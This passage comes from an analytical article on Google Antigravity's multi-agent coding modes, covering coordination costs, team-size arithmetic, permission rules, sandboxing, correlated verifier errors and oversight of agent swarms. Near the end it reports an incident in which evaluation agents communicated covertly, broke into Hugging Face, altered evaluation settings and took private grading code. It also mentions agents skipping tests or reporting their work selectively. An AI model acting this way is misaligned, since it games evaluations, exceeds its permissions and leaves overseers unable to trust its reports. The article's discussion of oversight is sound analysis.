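Google's August post also listed results on compressing language models and on optimisation, and it reported a score of 71% on TCSBench, a benchmark in theoretical computer science. The score suggests that the system still fails on a good part of the problems it tries.

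Vahab Mirrokni, a vice president at Google Research, wrote that all the work in the November post was "done in collaboration with human experts". Experts can contribute a lot without writing any code, by choosing a problem that the agents have a chance of solving, deciding which falsifiers to use, and noticing when a result is correct but useless. In the libgav1 project, a person probably decided to add the speed target, without which the decoder would have stayed four times too slow.

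This makes the two weeks spent on Zircon hard to interpret. If a kernel specialist prepared the project for a month and answered questions every day, that work would be a large part of the cost. A customer without such a specialist might get a much worse result from the same command.

Cornelißen notes that Google also gave no figure, in tokens or money, for the computing used by any of the projects. In May, Google had counted every model call and token used for its demonstration operating system.

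A similar project at GitHub suggests that agents have made such rewrites affordable. GitHub used its Copilot agents to move the software that runs them to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the result was 800,000 lines of production code and says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

The Zircon code is about as long, but its cost could be very different. When agents try several solutions at once, the failed ones cost money too, and a kernel may need more attempts per line than ordinary software. But Google pays less for its own models than its customers do.

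Outside researchers may soon fill some of these gaps. Cornelißen reports that 10,000 university researchers can apply for six months of free access to Google's highest tier.

### Why successive rounds can beat parallel agents

While developing /boost, Google examined records of earlier runs to see which ways of working had succeeded. Cornelißen reports that Google found successive rounds of writing and revising worked better on tightly coupled code than splitting the job among parallel agents.

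Code is tightly coupled when a change in one place forces changes in others. Suppose an online shop that has only used dollars starts selling in euros. One agent changes the shopping basket, a second changes refunds and a third changes invoices. All three have to decide which exchange rate to use when a customer pays for a euro order with a dollar gift card.

The basket agent uses the rate on the day of the order, while the refund agent uses the rate on the day of the refund. Each choice is reasonable and each agent's tests pass, but after the merge a customer who returns a coat may get back more than they paid.

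An agent that works in rounds is more likely to find the problem before it spreads. It finishes the basket, starts on refunds, and notices that it needs the original exchange rate, which the basket doesn't save. It goes back and stores the rate with each order, so the rate is already there when it reaches the invoices.

Parallel agents with a board could also settle which exchange rate to use, but one of them would first have to notice that there was a choice. The refund agent has no reason to ask if it assumes that today's rate is the obvious one. On tightly coupled code, a team can therefore spend much of the time it saved on finding and repairing such mismatches.

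This explanation makes Google's finding plausible, but the evidence for the finding is weak. Cornelißen doesn't report how many runs Google examined or how large the difference was. Records of old runs are also weaker evidence than an experiment, because users may have given their largest and messiest jobs to parallel teams, which alone would have made those teams fail more often. The finding is awkward for Google, which had released /swarm three days earlier, but it also supports /boost, which Google wants people to use.

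/boost itself includes some parallel work, according to Google's documentation. A mismatch is less likely if the agents try alternative repairs for the same fault, because only one repair has to go into the program.

### Controlled comparisons

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested the same question more systematically. It covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks for agents, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each configuration used one of five arrangements:

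- a single agent
- independent agents
- a centralised team
- a decentralised team
- a hybrid of the centralised and decentralised arrangements

The experiments standardised the tools, prompts and amount of computing. Standardising computing is especially important because a team of ten that uses ten times as much as one agent may do better just by making more attempts. Google's demonstrations don't rule this out. With equal computing, a team does better than one agent only if it gains more from dividing the work than it loses to messages and repeated reading.

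The main conclusion was that a team helps when the way it coordinates fits the task's structure, and that a poor fit lowers performance. So a team can do worse than a single agent with the same resources, which agrees with Google's finding about tightly coupled code.

Stronger models also did better on average in all five arrangements. Someone whose agent has failed at a task can therefore switch to a better model or use a team, and switching models is usually simpler to try.

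The study came out 11 months before /swarm. A swarm probably counts as a hybrid, since it has a coordinator and also lets workers address each other on the board. But we can't use an average for hybrids on six benchmarks to judge how this design performs on a large repository.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a newer experiment, measured how many tokens agent teams of different sizes used to develop applications. Its title comes from a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

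Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. The paper attributes the rise to coordination, which eventually uses more tokens than the larger team saves.

Teams of eight used the fewest tokens per agent, but this doesn't prove that eight is the best size for a swarm. The total number of tokens kept rising as the teams grew. Suppose four agents use 2 million tokens each, eight use 1.5 million each, and sixteen use 2 million each. The team of eight has the lowest average, but it uses 12 million tokens in total, compared with 8 million for the team of four. If both teams deliver an equally good application, the smaller one is cheaper. The larger team is worth the extra money only if it finishes sooner or does better work, and the average number of tokens per agent doesn't measure speed or quality.

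The number also depends on how well the team coordinates. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes an experiment at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An old and a new version of Cursor's agent swarm each built SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. The new version achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

The old swarm's database engine had 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 in the new one's. A single file caused 7,771 merge conflicts in the old swarm, while the worst file in the new one caused 47. Some of the old swarm's agents unknowingly built the same thing, which left the project with three duplicate packages for SQL, the language people use to query databases.

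Cursor dealt with the duplication by having planning agents write their decisions into shared design documents. It gave merge conflicts to an agent that had written neither side, and had other agents break up files that had grown too large. These changes also help human reviewers. Someone reading 300 lines an hour would need 214 hours to read the old engine and 33 to read the new one.

The experiment compared two swarms, so it doesn't show that either was better than a single agent. Cursor sells coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that swarms are affordable. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the overhead of coordination depends on a swarm's design, and that a lot of activity can make a bad design hard to notice.

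Dividing the work seems to help most when the parts hardly affect each other. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a security audit of the company's own software, with 512 source files and about 2.4 million tokens of code. Doubleword ran the audit once with a swarm and once with a single agent that could take in a long text. It concluded that a swarm can do better on both cost and output when a task is wide and divides easily.

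The size of the job makes this believable. A model that takes in a million tokens can't hold 2.4 million at once, so a single agent has to read the code in stages and may lose details from the first files by the time it reaches the last. Each of sixteen workers would have 32 files, or about 150,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of room.

But Doubleword was testing its own product on one job, and the agents were looking for candidate security problems. A longer list isn't better if many entries are false alarms. Dividing the files can also hide problems in how they work together. If one file relies on another to check a customer's password, and the other doesn't, two workers who each read one file may both find nothing wrong.

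### How team size affects time

A simple formula shows why a job's structure matters so much. It is an illustration with invented values, not a measurement of Antigravity:

relative time = s + (1 − s)/n + cn

Here s is the share of the work that agents can't divide, n is the number of workers, and c is the coordination time each worker adds. A relative time of 1 is the time a single agent would need with no coordination.

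If s = 0.2 and c = 0.01, a 100-hour job includes 20 hours of work that can't be divided, for example because the design has to be settled first. The workers share the other 80 hours equally, and each worker adds one hour of coordination. With nine workers, the job takes about 38 hours: 20 for the work that can't be divided, about 9 for the shared work, and 9 for coordination.

Now suppose the code is tightly coupled, so that s = 0.7. Only 30 hours of the work can be shared.

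| Workers | Relative time with s = 0.2 | Relative time with s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 1.01 |

With more workers, the shared part of the job takes less time but coordination takes more. The total time is lowest when these two times are equal, at n = √((1 − s)/c). That is about nine workers for the first job and between five and six for the second.

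The best team cuts the time by 62% on the first job but only 19% on the second. On the second job, a team of 30 takes as long as one worker and uses far more quota.

The largest possible time saving isn't always worth the extra agents it requires. On the first job, going from one worker to five saves 60 hours. Going from five to nine saves only 3 more, and the four extra agents also have to read the project and follow the board. Anyone with a limited quota would probably stop at five.

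If Antigravity cut the coordination time each worker adds to a tenth, the best team size for the first job would rise from nine workers to about 28, and the job would take 26 hours. The second job would still take more than 70 hours, because adding workers doesn't shorten the part that can't be divided.

The formula can understate the coordination in large teams because it assumes that each new worker adds the same amount, when a new worker may need to talk to everyone already there. Five workers form 10 pairs, and nine form 36. If each *pair* adds an hour, the best size for the first job is only four or five workers, and the job takes 46 hours.

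It also assumes that the divided work is as good as the undivided work. In the currency example, the parallel agents might finish first but then need another day to repair the refunds, which would cancel the time they seemed to save.

The best size of nine is close to the eight agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* only by coincidence. The values of s and c are invented, and the experiment's figure of eight is for tokens per agent, not time.

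### Choosing among subagents, /boost, /swarm and /teamwork

Google describes its four options mostly by the kind of work each one suits. Its page on /swarm emphasises tasks that named agents can split, while its page on /boost emphasises difficulty. In its August post, Google describes /teamwork as suited to complex challenges that take hours or days.

| Option | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
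| Subagent | A side task that ends in a report to the main agent | Find every page of a shop that shows a price |
| /boost | A complex coding task, a tricky bug or an algorithmic problem | Stop two customers from buying the same last pair of shoes |
| /swarm | A large project that splits into parts for parallel work | Add import from 30 kinds of sports watch |
| /teamwork | A complex problem that needs hours or days of attempts and criticism | Convert a kernel to Rust |

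A single agent, perhaps with a subagent or two, is the sensible place to start. Anthropic similarly recommends checking whether a lighter option is enough before setting up an agent team in Claude Code, and says that teams work best where exploring in parallel "adds real value".

When a single agent fails, the reason is a good guide to the next step. If it keeps producing wrong repairs for one bug, it needs better reasoning, so /boost is the natural choice, and ten workers would probably just get in each other's way. If it handles each watch format well but has 27 left to do, a swarm is a better fit because it can divide the remaining formats among several agents.

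Choosing between /swarm and /teamwork is harder because both start a team. /swarm makes more sense when the user can already name the parts and say how they should fit together, while /teamwork is better suited to problems where nobody knows yet which approach will work but success can be checked with a strong falsifier, such as an open mathematical problem or a decoder that has to produce identical pictures. The number of files doesn't settle the choice.

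Many projects need more than one option. The shop that wants to sell in euros could use /boost to work out how to store prices and exchange rates, since the basket, refunds and invoices all depend on that decision. Once that code passes its tests, a swarm could add the 12 separate payment services that European customers expect, with one worker for each.

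## What a person can see and control in a swarm

A user can read what the members of a swarm post to each other on the board, though Antigravity doesn't require this. The user can also decide which commands and edits need permission. These options give the user control only if they read the posts, consider approvals carefully and review the finished code.

### The dashboard

The swarm dashboard reportedly shows the board, a list of agents, and a graph of the work and messages between them. It fills a gap that Google admitted in May, when it said it had no suitable way for people to follow a team that ran for hours.

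In the training-log example, the list would contain ten agents, and the graph would show that four workers depend on @parser. If @parser stalled, the user could see which other pieces were at risk and then look on the board for the reason.

A post is only an agent's account of its work. If @cli posts "All tests pass", it may have run the whole test suite or only the three tests for its own command. To find out, the user has to look at the test output.

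The software engineering layout is the better choice for a swarm working on code, because the other layout hides the code changes. Copes notes that users can switch layouts at any time in the settings.

A large team can produce more messages than a person can read. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, spent three hours trying to build a thriving civilization in Minecraft. They sent about 5,900 messages, or 39 per agent per hour. At that rate, a swarm of ten would post about 390 messages an hour. At 15 seconds per message, reading them would take more than an hour and a half, so the user would fall further behind the longer the swarm ran.

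A swarm may post much less than this, since its members sleep when they have nothing to do. The Minecraft agents also sent direct messages, which the rest of the group could freely ignore.

Nobody had assigned a hierarchy in that experiment, but Ada, the first agent in the directory, became the leader, and others asked it for approval. In a swarm, the coordinator leads from the start, so a user with little time can first read its posts and the verifiers' reports of failed checks. This shortcut would miss some important decisions, such as @parser's choice of units for the whole program, which it posted to two other workers.

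### Approvals from many workers

Antigravity can ask the user before an agent runs a command. This works well with one agent, because the user usually knows what it is doing and why it needs the command. With a swarm, requests come from several agents at different stages of different jobs.

If each of six workers needs approval every ten minutes, the user gets a request every 100 seconds on average. If the user goes to lunch, all six workers may be waiting within ten minutes, and the monitor can't approve anything for the user.

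The user also needs to know which worker sent each request. A command that deletes a folder of sample logs is reasonable if it comes from @samples at the end of its work, but alarming if it comes from @docs. It isn't clear whether Antigravity collects the requests in the coordinator's conversation or shows them separately for each worker.

Google's Remote Control feature lets users operate desktop and terminal sessions from any browser. If it works with swarms, a user could answer the agents' requests while away from the computer. But approving a command on a phone, without the code in view, is a weaker check than approving it at the computer.

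Frequent permission requests tempt people to switch approvals off. In the forum discussion *Browser Use Issue allow always doesnt work*, Yasin_Hassanien complained that the browser agent kept asking for permission already given. The reply recommended changing the setting for terminal commands from "Request Review" to "Always Proceed". Following this advice would remove the user's chance to review terminal commands, and the browser requests might still continue.

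Some people choose this setting for speed. The blog post *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app* (2026) describes a team of subagents that built a hotel booking app while Antigravity had permission to run any terminal command. One agent designed the app, and then three more worked in parallel. Three permission requests that each took ten seconds to answer could have added 30 seconds to the 90-second run.

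The risk was small because the app was a new demonstration project. The same setting is much more dangerous when ten agents work for hours on a computer that holds passwords, customer data or other projects.

Claude Code's auto mode falls between these extremes. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that manual mode asks the user before certain kinds of action, while in auto mode a classifier reviews actions instead. A classifier can keep up with a busy team, but the user depends on another automatic judgment that may be wrong.

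### Permission rules and the terminal sandbox

Rules can reduce the number of requests without removing every check. *Google Antigravity* (2026), a machine-written page on the Enola wiki, describes each rule as an action followed by a target. For example, `command(git)` covers running Git, and `write_file(src/)` covers writing to the folder "src". A rule can allow an action, deny it, or make Antigravity ask first. When several rules apply, deny takes priority over ask, and ask over allow.

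The runner in the training-log example might set these rules:

| Rule | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `write_file(src/)` | Allow | Workers can edit the program without asking |
| `write_file(src/checked-tests/)` | Deny | Workers can't edit the tests the runner has already approved |
| `command(git)` | Ask | Workers need approval to run Git |

An edit to an approved test matches the first two rules, and Antigravity blocks it because deny takes priority. The third rule is probably too strict for a swarm, since every worker uses Git to save commits.

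If swarms follow the project's permissions, as Google's earlier agent teams did, every worker has the same rules. That makes it hard to protect the tests, because @api-tests has to write tests that @parser shouldn't change. Keeping approved tests in a separate, protected folder helps, but new tests remain unprotected until someone moves them there.

The coordinator's brief can set a different limit for each worker, but these limits are only instructions. If the coordinator tells @parser to edit only the parser folder, @parser can still edit any other folder the permission rules allow. The brief helps prevent accidents, but it isn't reliable protection for anything important.

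Rules can also fail to match the commands they are meant to cover. In *Terminal allow list doesn't work?*, a forum user had allowed `gradlew`, a program that builds and tests code, but Antigravity 1.23.2 still asked for confirmation. This happened because the agent started the program in different ways, such as with a forward slash or a backslash, and each version needed its own entry. Six workers may use more variants than one agent. A variant missing from the allow list only causes an unnecessary confirmation request, but one missing from a deny list could let an agent run a command the user meant to block.

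Permission rules control whether a command can start, and a sandbox limits what it can do while it runs. Suppose the user lets workers run the tests without asking, and one worker writes a faulty test that deletes files outside the project. The permission rule allows the test command, but a sandbox could stop the deletion.

Antigravity's terminal sandbox was off by default and available only on macOS, according to an early version of Google's documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess. It used macOS's Seatbelt security feature. DeepakNess turned the sandbox on, but it kept prompting for a command that changes the ownership of a folder belonging to npm, a tool for installing JavaScript libraries. DeepakNess found this "annoying as hell" and turned the sandbox off again.

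Google may have fixed this since then. If not, the problem could be worse in a swarm, because each worktree may need its own libraries, and six workers could all hit the same block. It makes sense to check that the sandbox is on and test it with one agent before starting a team.

### Records after the swarm has finished

It isn't clear how long Antigravity keeps a board after a swarm finishes, or whether a user can export it. This matters because some mistakes appear much later.

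Suppose that three weeks after the swarm has finished, the runner enters a half marathon as 1:45 and gets the warning about an impossible pace. The runner wants to know why the program doesn't accept this as one hour and 45 minutes. Git's history shows which lines changed and when, but the coordinator gave the reason in a post on the board. Without the board, the runner would have to work it out from the code.

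Git may not show which worker made the change either. It takes the author's name from the computer's settings, so all the workers' commits may carry the name of the person who ran the swarm unless Antigravity gives each worker its own. Separate branches help, but people often delete them after merging.

According to Real Python, users can also inspect artifacts such as plans, screenshots and recordings without going through low-level logs. Artifacts are good for seeing what a worker built but less useful for an audit, because a walkthrough written by the worker may leave out a failed test or a command it shouldn't have run.

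Users who may need a record later can ask the coordinator to save each important decision in a file in the repository, with the reason and the workers involved. The file would remain even if the board was lost, but it would be a summary by one of the agents under review, so a copy of the original posts is better for sensitive work.

### Decisions between the user's checks

The coordinator can add workers and give them new instructions while the user is away. This lets a swarm deal with unexpected problems, but it also lets a job grow beyond what the user had in mind.

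Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a swarm to move customer accounts to a new database. The owner approves the plan at 9:00 and returns at noon. At 9:40, a worker posts that many accounts share an email address. The coordinator treats them as duplicates and adds a worker to merge them. By noon, the new worker has merged 3,000 accounts, some of which belonged to different members of the same family.

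The owner could have read about the decision on the board at 9:41, but had no reason to look. The verifier might not flag the decision either. If it treats the coordinator's decision as a requirement, it will check that each email address has only one account, and the check will pass.

The owner could have reduced the risk by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "Ask me before you delete or merge customer records." A permission rule that makes Antigravity ask before any agent runs the database program would be stronger, because it doesn't depend on the coordinator following the instruction. The safest option is to give the swarm a copy of the data, so the owner can throw away a bad result.

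If the owner notices the mistake, the natural way to correct it is to tell the coordinator in ordinary conversation. But the correction still has to reach the worker, which may be in the middle of a long command, so the owner may need to stop the work first and explain afterwards.

### When the verifier runs on the same model

A verifier should catch some of the mistakes that users don't have time to find, but it may make the same mistakes as the workers if it runs on the same model.

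Suppose a swarm's workers introduce 20 faults. A verifier that misses one in ten at random would let two through. But if half of the faults come from mistaken beliefs that the verifier shares, it would miss all ten of those and one of the others, so 11 would get through. A second verifier on the same model would probably catch the fault missed at random, but not the ten that come from shared beliefs.

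*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), a study of more than 350 models, suggests that shared errors are common. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Choosing a verifier from another company therefore helps, but less than one might hope.

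The 60% figure covers only test questions that both models got wrong, and choosing an answer to a test question is different from inspecting code and running it. The figure therefore isn't the share of faults that a verifier would miss.

Models may also rate similar models too highly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved.

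Some evidence favours a separate verifier, even one running on the same model. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui gave 14 models the same errors either as part of the model's own answer or as text from the user. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct when the text came from the user. A verifier receives the workers' code from outside, so it may catch errors that the workers would miss in their own conversations.

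All three studies used models much older than Gemini 4, and none tested a swarm, so their exact figures probably don't apply to /swarm. The general problem is likely to remain, because a new model also has gaps in its knowledge and every copy of it shares them.

Agents that have read different things can make up for some of this. That is how the problem with 1:45 in the training log was exposed. A verifier that starts from the user's request is more useful than one that reads the worker's explanation first, because the explanation may lead it to repeat the worker's mistake.

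A user can also have another company's model review the changes. For example, after the swarm finishes, the user could open a new conversation, select Claude and ask it to look for faults. This uses more quota, but it can catch some errors that a second Gemini verifier would miss.

### Tests and human review

Swarm users can write the most important tests themselves and make them read-only, which gives some of the benefit of the falsifiers Cornelißen describes in /teamwork. In the shop example, a test with two family members who share an email address would have exposed the bad merge.

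The user can still review the final changes before accepting them. This is the strongest reply to the worry that nobody reads the board, since a bad decision does little harm if someone catches it before the code is used. This final review doesn't help with actions that take effect immediately, such as merging real customer accounts or sending an email.

Review is also hardest on the large projects for which Google recommends /swarm. If a team writes 20,000 lines in a day, reading them at 300 lines an hour could take its user more than a week and a half of full-time work.

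Most people won't read all the code, so the parts that handle money, passwords or stored data deserve attention first, followed by changes to existing tests and the places where different workers' code meets. The board can help people find other code that may still be weak, because it shows where two workers disagreed at length or a check failed several times.

### What users see in other companies' teams

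Documentation from three of Google's rivals suggests that TestingCatalog, a news site that covers new AI features, was too broad in claiming that rivals mostly hide how their agents coordinate.

In Claude Code's agent teams, which Anthropic introduced in February 2026, a lead agent and its teammates share a task list and can message each other. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can open any teammate's session, follow its work and write to it directly. Teammates start with the lead's permission settings, and their requests for approval go to the lead's session. Anthropic warns that these requests can become disruptive and recommends approving common operations in advance.

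Kimi's agent swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, relies less on conversation. Moonshot introduced it in January 2026 with the model Kimi K2.5, which could create up to 100 subagents for one job. The main agent assigns tasks, and the subagents return their results without the full record of how they got them. This keeps the main agent's conversation short and leaves little discussion between subagents for a user to read.

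Grok Heavy, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has several agents work on the same question and compare their answers. Much of this work is hidden from users. According to xAI's documentation in early 2026, developers using a multi-agent version of Grok would see the lead agent's answer and tool calls but get the other agents' work only in encrypted form.

TestingCatalog's claim therefore fits Grok well, but not Claude Code. Kimi is somewhere in between, because its agents exchange fewer messages. Like Google, Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, has a shared board. Vercel's is experimental and lets agents coordinate tasks and exchange information across different tools.

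/swarm makes it easier to follow a whole team because all the agents' messages are on one board, which a user trying to understand a disagreement would probably prefer. Claude Code gives the user a more direct way to correct a particular agent, which would probably be preferable once the user knows which agent is at fault.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal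 the answers.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". According to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers on 19 July. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

One important similarity with /swarm is that a shared channel lets every agent use what one of them has found, whether a useful fact or a harmful shortcut. If one worker in a swarm posts that a slow test can be skipped, five others may skip it too. Without the channel, each would have to find the shortcut itself.

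The settings are otherwise very different, so the incident isn't evidence that a swarm is likely to attack anything. OpenAI's agents were working on security tasks and were not supposed to communicate, while Google designed the board so that agents could cooperate on a user's code. The swarm in the training-log example has ten agents rather than 1,200, and the user can read their posts and stop them.

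The board may not show all of a swarm's coordination, because workers also share a repository and can leave information for each other in code comments, commit messages and files. Most of this is normal and useful, and workers have little reason to avoid a board they are supposed to use. But someone investigating a swarm's behaviour should look at the files and commands as well as the posts.
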